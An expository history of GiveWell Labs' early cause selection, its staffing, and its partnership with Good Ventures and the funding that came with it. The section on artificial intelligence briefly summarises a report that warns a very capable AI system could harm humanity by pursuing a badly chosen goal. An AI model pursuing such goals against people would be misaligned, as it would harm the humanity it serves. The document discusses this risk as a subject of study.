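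Ease of study had a lot to do with how causes ranked. GiveWell was still "learning how to learn" for most of 2013, and it picked causes partly because a short investigation seemed likely to work on them. Most of its reports were about policy or catastrophic risks, the fields it then felt ready to commit to. The ranking reflects what generalists could learn from a few phone calls as well as where money would do most good, though this doesn't mean the choices were bad. Global health, which GiveWell knew best, fell behind because GiveWell's experience was in judging charities that deliver proven interventions. It didn't yet know how a large, flexible funder should judge a whole cause such as malaria control.

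### Policy

GiveWell made policy a higher priority because it decided that it could no longer ignore the area. In April 2013 Karnofsky divided most philanthropy into delivering services, funding research and political advocacy, and admitted that GiveWell understood only the first. Governments have far more money than foundations, so a small influence on a government could achieve more than a large programme of direct aid.

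*GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* (Karnofsky, 2013) listed seven candidates for deeper study, including labour mobility, meaning easier migration for work, and criminal justice reform. The following year, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky compared policy causes on importance, tractability and crowdedness (how much others were already doing). He thought GiveWell could tell a hugely important area from a minor one but could say little more with confidence. So it looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did reasonably well on the other two.

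Criminal justice reform stood out because change seemed achievable. American prisons held a historically high number of people, crime was falling and states were short of money. Some conservatives had begun to support shorter or fewer prison sentences if the public stayed safe. Steven Teles, a political scientist who had studied philanthropy's role in politics, told GiveWell that state laws might change within a few years. After a medium-depth investigation and some grants, GiveWell believed that some promising approaches were underfunded. GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts* announced that Good Ventures had agreed to give Pew $3 million for work with state governments.

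Labour mobility stood out for its importance. A worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn several times as much, a far larger gain than any aid programme GiveWell knew of could offer. Some economists estimated that enough extra migration could raise the world's annual output by about half. GiveWell found no other philanthropist who funded migration as a way to reduce poverty.

Whether the cause was neglected depended on how GiveWell defined it. Few people campaigned for migration to help the world's poor, but US immigration policy as a whole was one of the most bitterly contested subjects in politics, and business groups and large foundations were already involved. Karnofsky said that what a new funder could add was "very much an open question", and he had not finished reviewing the arguments against migration. The economists' estimate is a poor guide to what a grant would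 achieve, because it describes a change that no campaign was close to winning.

GiveWell was slower to prioritize factory farming. By September 2013 it thought that campaigns against the abuse of farm animals received much less money than other animal charities but could help far more animals. It still hadn't decided how to weigh animal suffering against human suffering. In 2014 it was studying the cause at medium depth, largely because one employee was interested, but ranked it below criminal justice, migration and macroeconomic policy.

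### Science

GiveWell Labs spent much of its early research time on meta-research. The field was new, so people with little experience could still get into its meetings, and GiveWell had complained about poor research practices for years. Its first medium-depth report covered open science, the part of the field concerned with making research freely available and easy to check. GiveWell came away lukewarm, because open science already had more organisations and donors than many other candidate causes, and GiveWell was less sure of its importance.

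Direct funding of science was harder to investigate. Karnofsky talked to about five major funders, read half of a biology textbook, went to a meeting on cancer research and spent a lot of time with Dario Amodei, who was advising GiveWell informally. He concluded that scientific advisers were much more central in science than experts were in other fields. A generalist could get a fair idea of the migration debate by phoning a few people, but in biology GiveWell needed someone who could tell it which neglected ideas were any good.

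By March 2014 GiveWell had recruited several advisers on a trial basis and hoped to understand science by early 2015 as well as it already understood US policy. Science fell in GiveWell's order of priority because GiveWell couldn't yet judge it, though it had found no evidence that science was a poor cause.

### Catastrophic risks

Through its work on climate change, GiveWell became interested in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It focused mainly on reflecting some sunlight away from Earth, which might cool the planet quickly and cheaply if warming turned out much worse than expected. In a medium-depth investigation, GiveWell found only about $10 million a year of identifiable funding worldwide. It wanted to support research and rules for using the technology, without encouraging anyone to use it. Some critics feared that even research would weaken efforts to cut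 emissions. GiveWell thought this fairly unlikely but remained wary.

In June 2014, Alexander Berger, who led many of the investigations, ranked biosecurity first, geoengineering second and artificial intelligence third in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014). Biosecurity covers natural pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous biological research. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one US foundation working on it. Several experts had told GiveWell that the country was badly prepared.

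Natural risks other than pandemics ranked lower. Berger argued that the natural risk of extinction is probably much lower than 10% every 10,000 years, because humans have survived for several hundred thousand years. At a 10% risk, their chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. As Berger acknowledged, the argument has a known flaw, because only a species that has survived can look back and count the years. But it fits the evidence on particular risks. The yearly chance of an asteroid causing a possible global catastrophe is about 1 in 700,000, or 1 in 7,000 over a century. NASA has found 93% of the asteroids that are large enough, which reduces the remaining chance to about 1 in 100,000 per century. Very large volcanic eruptions may be more likely, at up to 1 in 100 per century, but nobody can prevent them.

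Human history is not similarly reassuring about new technologies such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology, which are only decades old. Berger left nuclear weapons out of his top three because philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on the issue. The 2012 survey had made the field look almost empty because only two of 82 foundations worked on non-proliferation, but the number of foundations is a poor measure of how much money they give.

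### The report on artificial intelligence

GiveWell began a shallow investigation of artificial intelligence (AI) in January 2014 but didn't finish it before GiveWell Labs was renamed. In 2012, Karnofsky had explained why GiveWell Labs, though open to any giving opportunity, did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on preventing an AI catastrophe. He thought the charity had neglected the possibility of AI that works as a tool, like Google Maps, which shows people a route without acting on its own. He also thought it had few impressive endorsements or achievements, but he found the wider field of preventing human extinction fairly promising.

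In the June 2014 ranking, Berger was inclined to defer to AI researchers, most of whom seemed unworried about powerful AI systems acting on their own. Karnofsky rated the cause considerably higher. He suspected these researchers had not thought hard about the danger, and he thought the stakes were large enough to justify work with a fairly low chance of success.

GiveWell then paused the study to wait for a conference on the subject. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the finished report, came out in August 2015, a year after GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. The two main dangers it covered were that people could use advanced AI as a weapon or for social control, and that a very capable system could harm humanity by pursuing a badly chosen goal. The timing and likelihood of both were highly uncertain. The report concluded that the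 danger was plausible and the stakes large enough to justify preparing, but that campaigning for regulation would be premature. Few people were working on the problem, and the two established institutes had budgets of about $1 million each.

Karnofsky later explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that the lack of expert support for the Singularity Institute meant that experts had strong arguments against it. He came to believe that no established field had studied the question, so there were no experts of the kind he had been looking for. Shallow investigations depend on experts' conventional wisdom, so they work less well for causes that have no experts yet, and those causes may be the most neglected.

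### The dispute over long-run effects

In the August 2013 phone call, Karnofsky spoke to Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can and to Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Nick Beckstead about whether GiveWell Labs was asking its questions in the right order. The four wanted GiveWell Labs to do more work on flow-through effects, the later and indirect results of doing good. For example, a child who survives malaria may grow up to earn money, have children and contribute to the economy. One of them suggested that GiveWell spend less time measuring how many deaths bednets prevent and more studying how a country with fewer child deaths might look in 50 or 1,000 years.

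Karnofsky agreed that these questions were very important, but doubted that GiveWell could answer them. Economists had spent years studying how child deaths affect birth rates and growth without settling the question. A rough calculation about the distant future would never persuade him to drop a promising cause, but he could quickly learn which causes were crowded by making a few phone calls. He would leave long-run effects until he had a list of good causes to compare.

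The others replied that the two kinds of research help each other, since knowing which changes matter most helps a funder decide where to look for opportunities. Wiblin proposed that about six people try it for two years. He thought they would more likely than not produce few concrete recommendations, but that success would be very valuable. Karnofsky said he would be glad to see somebody else do this.

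The participants disagreed about factory farming. One argued that healthier people can improve the world, while better-treated chickens cannot, so a funder who cares about the long run can quickly set the cause aside. Karnofsky accepted that helping people probably has larger indirect effects. But many of history's most useful achievements had results nobody predicted, and he thought an unusually good opportunity in any field might do the same. This is a reason to keep an open mind, but it applies to almost every cause, so it gives little help in choosing between them.

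That November, Beckstead and Shulman (2013) argued for putting the long run first in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*. They reasoned that humanity may last for a very long time and grow very large, so nearly all the good anyone can do lies in the future. How well people handle new technology over the next hundred years could affect that whole future, and philanthropists could slightly improve the odds. Beckstead and Shulman would therefore give more weight to good institutions and forecasting, and less to immediate gains in health, than a funder concerned mainly with the present.

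They named five causes to investigate first: immigration reform, catastrophic risks, meta-research, better forecasting, and organisations that help people give effectively. GiveWell Labs was already studying the first three. When Tuna asked how their approach differed from GiveWell's and Good Ventures', Shulman called the approaches "quite similar", though he thought he and Beckstead might care more about the long run than GiveWell did.

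Berger gave his own answer in March 2014, in a conversation that Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute) summarised. He thought that answers to questions such as how good economic growth is would rarely change a decision, mainly because they are so hard to determine. For example, Karnofsky expected indirect effects to be large compared with immediate ones and Berger did not, but this seemed to contribute little to their disagreements about what GiveWell Labs should do.

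The overlap between the two lists of causes supports Berger's argument, at least for migration and meta-research, which look good whether one cares about the next decade or the next thousand years. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Three months later, he estimated that most natural catastrophic risks cause perhaps hundreds or thousands of expected deaths a year, and wrote that they could be much more important depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. A funder who gives those generations no weight has little reason to prioritize asteroids over malaria.

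## Who did the work, who paid for it, and what were the objections?

GiveWell had planned to give Labs a quarter of its research time, but a few weeks after the launch it put everyone back on the search for top charities, so that it would have them ready for the 2011 holiday season. In its plan for 2012, GiveWell ranked Labs slightly above that search, because the charities it already recommended could still use more money. Recommending a project was only its third goal for Labs, after learning which fields were promising and studying one in depth, and it thought it might not get that far within the year. (It did, with the small grant to the US Cochrane Center.)

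### Too little time

GiveWell's rule for 2012 was to do enough ordinary research to meet donors' demand for top charities and then give priority to Labs. In *GiveWell's Plan for 2013*, Karnofsky (2013) admitted that the rule had not worked. Meeting demand could also mean studying the existing charities more closely, and there was no limit to how much of this GiveWell could do. New research on bednets and deworming had taken up a lot of the founders' time, and Labs had made much less progress than they had hoped.

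The extra research had not changed GiveWell's recommendations. Its list of top charities had changed only because a new group, GiveDirectly, had emerged. In March 2013, Karnofsky took this as a sign that GiveWell was using its time badly, and planned for it to spend more research time on Labs than on its traditional work (*Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013*).

GiveWell missed that target too, though for less worrying reasons. The people it had in mind when it set the target did spend most of their hours on Labs. But GiveWell hired more people than it expected, growing from five full-time employees at the start of the year to ten by October (GiveWell, 2013), and most of the Labs work was too exploratory for junior staff. The new hires mostly updated charity reviews and did other routine work.

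### Staff, friends and consultants

Karnofsky looked into science and politics himself, while Berger led the shallow and medium-depth investigations. In May 2013 Hassenfeld was handling the history project and managing other staff. Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, worked for Good Ventures, not GiveWell, but she took part in the investigations. GiveWell's notes of a staff meeting list a communications strategy as her task.

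On science, Karnofsky got the most help from Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who shared a house with him. GiveWell's *Exploring life sciences funding* (2014) describes his help. Amodei recommended reading, answered Karnofsky's questions about cell biology at length and introduced him to other scientists. Amodei and people he knew also organised the scientific meetings that Karnofsky attended. Some of these were meetings of Vannevar, a group Amodei had started to make research more efficient and collaborative. By January 2014 GiveWell had begun to pay Amodei with money from Good Ventures.

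Karnofsky reported in April 2013 that Paul Christiano, a volunteer, had talked to people in computer science, with advice from GiveWell, to explore whether meta-research could help their field. Nick Beckstead, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more of a critic. He argued with Karnofsky about long-run effects in the August 2013 phone call, then wrote up an alternative approach with Carl Shulman. Berger said in March 2014 that Beckstead and Shulman did similar research in their own time.

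GiveWell wanted five to ten part-time scientific advisers, from postdoctoral researchers to very senior scientists. Amodei and his contacts assessed each candidate's science, and Karnofsky assessed whether the person suited GiveWell. Karen Wager-Smith, a former life scientist, warned in a comment that successful academics would favour research that satisfied their curiosity over research that cured people. She thought GiveWell should consult patients, and scientists who had directly improved people's health. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell was looking seriously at both sides. The selection process strengthened her objection, because scientists from one network were helping to choose the advisers who would judge the question.

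Consultants did some of the narrower work. Two studied drug policy for Good Ventures, and Soskis studied the history of philanthropy. GiveWell also looked for people to blog about philanthropy and talked to three writers about a paid trial, but it had trouble finding anyone with the time or inclination to write much.

GiveWell was more hopeful about contracting out the medium-depth studies. In May 2013, it planned to finish a report on meta-research that a subject expert or consulting firm could use as a template for a similar report on another cause. It expected to spend a lot of time finding, briefing and managing these contractors, and thought this was worth doing only for the longer studies. By September it had found nobody suitable, and its full-time staff had done every investigation.

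Karnofsky did not explain what had been wrong with the candidates, but the job was probably hard to describe. In May, GiveWell was still asking consultants and other funders for good examples of such a report. It was also still learning which facts about a cause should affect its decisions, and a contractor could not easily learn that for it.

### The partnership with Good Ventures

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and he and Tuna planned to give away most of it during their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December, she announced in *Guest post from Cari Tuna* that Good Ventures was giving $750,000 to GiveWell's two top-ranked charities, two-thirds of it to the Against Malaria Foundation. Good Ventures also gave $50,000 to GiveWell itself that month, according to its *GiveWell — General Support*, and another $50,000 in January 2013.

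Tuna spent about a year talking to philanthropists and advisers and decided that GiveWell came closest to sharing the values of her foundation, Good Ventures. *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky 2012) announced in June 2012 that the two organisations would "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped. They kept one list of priorities, divided the work between them and tried to share confidential documents. They also experimented with screening and training new employees together. If they could not agree, which had not happened yet, each would decide how to use its own money and staff. GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013, partly to be closer to Good Ventures.

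Karnofsky admitted the arrangement was unusual and might turn out to be a bad idea. He thought it suited charities better than companies, because charities have no profits to divide. But it gave Tuna several roles that most organisations would keep separate. She sat on GiveWell's board, helped to investigate causes and ran the foundation GiveWell expected to be the first to act on its advice.

### The 2012 board paper

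GiveWell's board met on 9 August 2012 to discuss how much the organisation should change. In a paper for that meeting, GiveWell considered whether to keep its two traditional requirements, proven programmes and gifts without conditions. It listed five options:

1. Keep both requirements.
2. Relax only one of them.
3. Relax both.
4. Relax both for one part of GiveWell and cap the hours spent on it.
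5. Relax both, but make sure that donors who want charities of the old kind can still find enough of them.

The fourth option was GiveWell Labs as it then existed. The founders preferred the fifth, which would remove the cap and protect ordinary donors with a promise to meet their demand. Six months later, Karnofsky found this promise unworkable because he could not say when GiveWell had done enough to keep it.

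The founders also proposed to do less for people who could give at most $250,000 a year. GiveWell would keep finding charities for them and answering their emails, but it would automate its thank-you notes and cut back on outreach.

Good Ventures had provided about 10% of GiveWell's operating budget for 2011. GiveWell was willing to spend up to 20 hours a week on "general support" for the foundation, with at most 10 of those hours coming from GiveWell's founders. The limit included interviewing people for jobs at Good Ventures, but not advising it on which of other foundations' projects to fund, because GiveWell wanted to learn about those foundations anyway. Most of the partnership was work that both organisations wanted to do, so it fell outside the limit.

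The board decided that GiveWell would not merge with Good Ventures or become a consultant to it or any other large funder. Neither side had proposed a merger, but the founders had listed it as a possibility. They also promised that GiveWell would publicly criticise Good Ventures when criticism was deserved.

### How much should Good Ventures pay?

Because of the new hires, GiveWell expected to spend about $1.2 million in the year from August 2013, up from about $550,000 in 2012. It expected only about $850,000 in income, but its $900,000 in reserves could cover the shortfall. Good Ventures might also have been willing to pay for much more of the research.

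GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) gives two reasons for not relying on Good Ventures. If the two organisations fell out, GiveWell would have to shrink suddenly, and the fear of this would make it hard to stay independent. GiveWell would also have less reason to serve ordinary donors if they no longer paid for its work. It therefore planned to raise about 80% of its core budget from other sources. The core budget covered what GiveWell would need if the partnership ended, including its generalist staff. Good Ventures could pay for all other research, which was temporary and specialised.

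A reader, Jonathan Kaufelt, suggested that Good Ventures guarantee several years of funding in case its partnership with GiveWell ended. GiveWell had already discussed this idea with the foundation. GiveWell replied that a guarantee would reduce the first risk at a high cost to Good Ventures but would not help keep GiveWell accountable to ordinary donors.

Berger publicly disagreed with his employers. He guessed that GiveWell split its core budget evenly between Labs and its traditional research, at about $600,000 each. Donors other than Good Ventures would provide about $620,000, and he thought they gave mainly because of the traditional research. He therefore counted their money as covering that half, which left the whole gap of about $350,000 in funding for Labs. Since Good Ventures would be the first to use the Labs research, Berger thought it was fine for Good Ventures to pay more. He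 still encouraged individuals to give, because the founders were going to spend time raising the money anyway.

Berger answers the worry about accountability fairly well, because ordinary donors would still pay for the research they used. The argument is weaker on GiveWell's independence, because the same people worked on both kinds of research. If GiveWell had broken with Good Ventures, it could still have lost staff it needed for its charity recommendations.

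Shulman wrote in *How to think about displacing Good Ventures in funding GiveWell Labs?* (2013), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, that if Good Ventures would fill any funding gap, a gift to GiveWell left the foundation with more money to invest and give away later. That could still be a good use of money for a donor who trusted Good Ventures' judgment. Ben Kuhn replied that GiveWell's founders would keep fundraising until they had enough from individuals, so a gift might instead give them more time for research.

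The philosopher William MacAskill suggested that Good Ventures put about $5 million into a fund that would match every dollar other people gave to GiveWell. GiveWell answered that this would raise the foundation's share to half, which it considered too much. A less generous match would avoid that problem, but it would commit Good Ventures to not making up the difference if individuals gave too little.

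By December 2013, GiveWell had reduced the gap to about $100,000, mostly with the help of a few very large donors. It said its policy on Good Ventures' role was still "somewhat in flux".

The 20% share also understates how much Good Ventures was paying. In November 2013 Good Ventures gave GiveWell $675,000 for research expenses, which GiveWell planned to spend on consultants. The month before, GiveWell had projected about $100,000 of specialised research expenses for the year, on top of $240,000 from Good Ventures for its core budget. GiveWell could pass any unspent money to other organisations, so some of the $675,000 may never have paid for research.

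### The first $1 million

The donors who committed at least $1 million to GiveWell Labs before its launch remain anonymous. In 2011, Karnofsky described them only as large donors who could give more if GiveWell found excellent opportunities. GiveWell does not seem to have published whether it received their money or how it spent it. Nothing in the published record connects their commitment to Good Ventures' $1 million for the malaria project in Myanmar.

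In 2013, GiveWell tracked only $0.90 million in donations to Labs recommendations, compared with $17.36 million to its top charities. But GiveWell had offered the $1 million as proof that Labs would have real money to spend, and had promised to show outsiders how it made its choices. Donors who wanted to check that promise would have had good reason to ask where the first $1 million went.

### Three objections

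*Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction* (Karnofsky, June 2012) answered three criticisms of GiveWell's plans. Some people feared that GiveWell would no longer be neutral if it helped design the projects it funded, because it might rank them above charities with their own plans. Karnofsky promised to keep GiveWell's own projects clearly separate from those charities on its website, so that donors could ignore them. He also said that GiveWell strongly preferred gifts without conditions and did not have enough staff to run projects.

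A clear label would warn donors about possible bias, but, as Karnofsky acknowledged, it would not stop GiveWell from spending too much time on its own ideas. The critics also did not mention possible pressure from a single large funder, a risk that GiveWell took seriously enough to write a budget rule about the following year.

Other critics thought GiveWell should stick to global health, where it had built its reputation and the data were unusually good. Karnofsky replied that people had noticed GiveWell for its fresh approach to giving, and that it had little expertise in health. He said that refusing to look at causes that might be better would betray its mission. He expected the growing staff to spend at least as much time on global health over the next few years as they had over the previous few.

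The critics were right about the short term. GiveWell fell behind on Labs in 2012 because it kept working on health, and in 2013 it cut its plans for health to make room for Labs. It still planned to update its reviews of top charities and consider exceptional new ones, but it stopped prioritizing deeper study of the evidence and charities slightly weaker than its first choice. Karnofsky had a good reason to accept these cuts, because a year of extra work on health had not changed any recommendations.

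The third worry was that GiveWell would become less open and systematic in fields where it could not measure results. Karnofsky agreed that this was a real risk, but argued that GiveWell could still publish its reasoning and main assumptions. He also argued that it had to try, because it could hardly tell other philanthropists to be systematic if it was systematic only where measurement was easiest.

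GiveWell was more open about its research than systematic in choosing causes. It published its cause reports and notes from many conversations, though much of what it heard from large foundations was off the record. By September 2013 Karnofsky was warning that choosing causes involved deep judgment calls on which even GiveWell's staff might not agree. He said he would try to explain each choice but would not wait for an explicit framework before making it. Readers could therefore see much of what GiveWell had learned about a cause but could not predict which causes it would choose.

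### Two audiences and two organisations

In February 2013 Karnofsky thought GiveWell might have two audiences. He believed a sizable group of donors valued its proven charities and cared nothing for its work on new causes. GiveWell surveyed its followers, and over 95% of respondents were interested in or open to at least one kind of research outside its traditional work. About 70% were interested in or open to work on political advocacy or global catastrophic risks, which GiveWell considered the most controversial areas. People who had given $10,000 or more answered similarly.

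The survey made Karnofsky less worried about a split, but it was a weak test because the people who answered already followed GiveWell closely, and being open to an idea didn't commit them to anything. A year later, the founders again expected the two kinds of research to attract very different people.

In March 2014 GiveWell said it expected Labs to become a separate organisation eventually. Donors trusted GiveWell because it was thorough and supported its recommendations with plenty of evidence. The founders wanted Labs to take on controversial subjects and back risky projects for which such evidence could not exist. A scandal over one of these could also damage trust in the charity recommendations.

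GiveWell was not ready to divide its staff, because it did not yet know where each person would fit best and lacked the managers to run two organisations. It started with a new name, because people found it hard to see from "GiveWell Labs" that Good Ventures was an equal partner, and other wealthy donors might be more willing to join under a neutral name.

After GiveWell Labs was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, Good Ventures still described it as "housed within GiveWell". *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argues that GiveWell should either completely separate its public recommendations from its advice to a single foundation, or admit that the recommendations came from people who were in effect Good Ventures' staff.

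Open Philanthropy legally separated from GiveWell in 2017, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative think tank. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* lists Karnofsky as a former co-executive director as of June 2017. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, while Hassenfeld stayed at GiveWell. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It committed $175 million for 2026 to opportunities recommended by GiveWell, its former parent.
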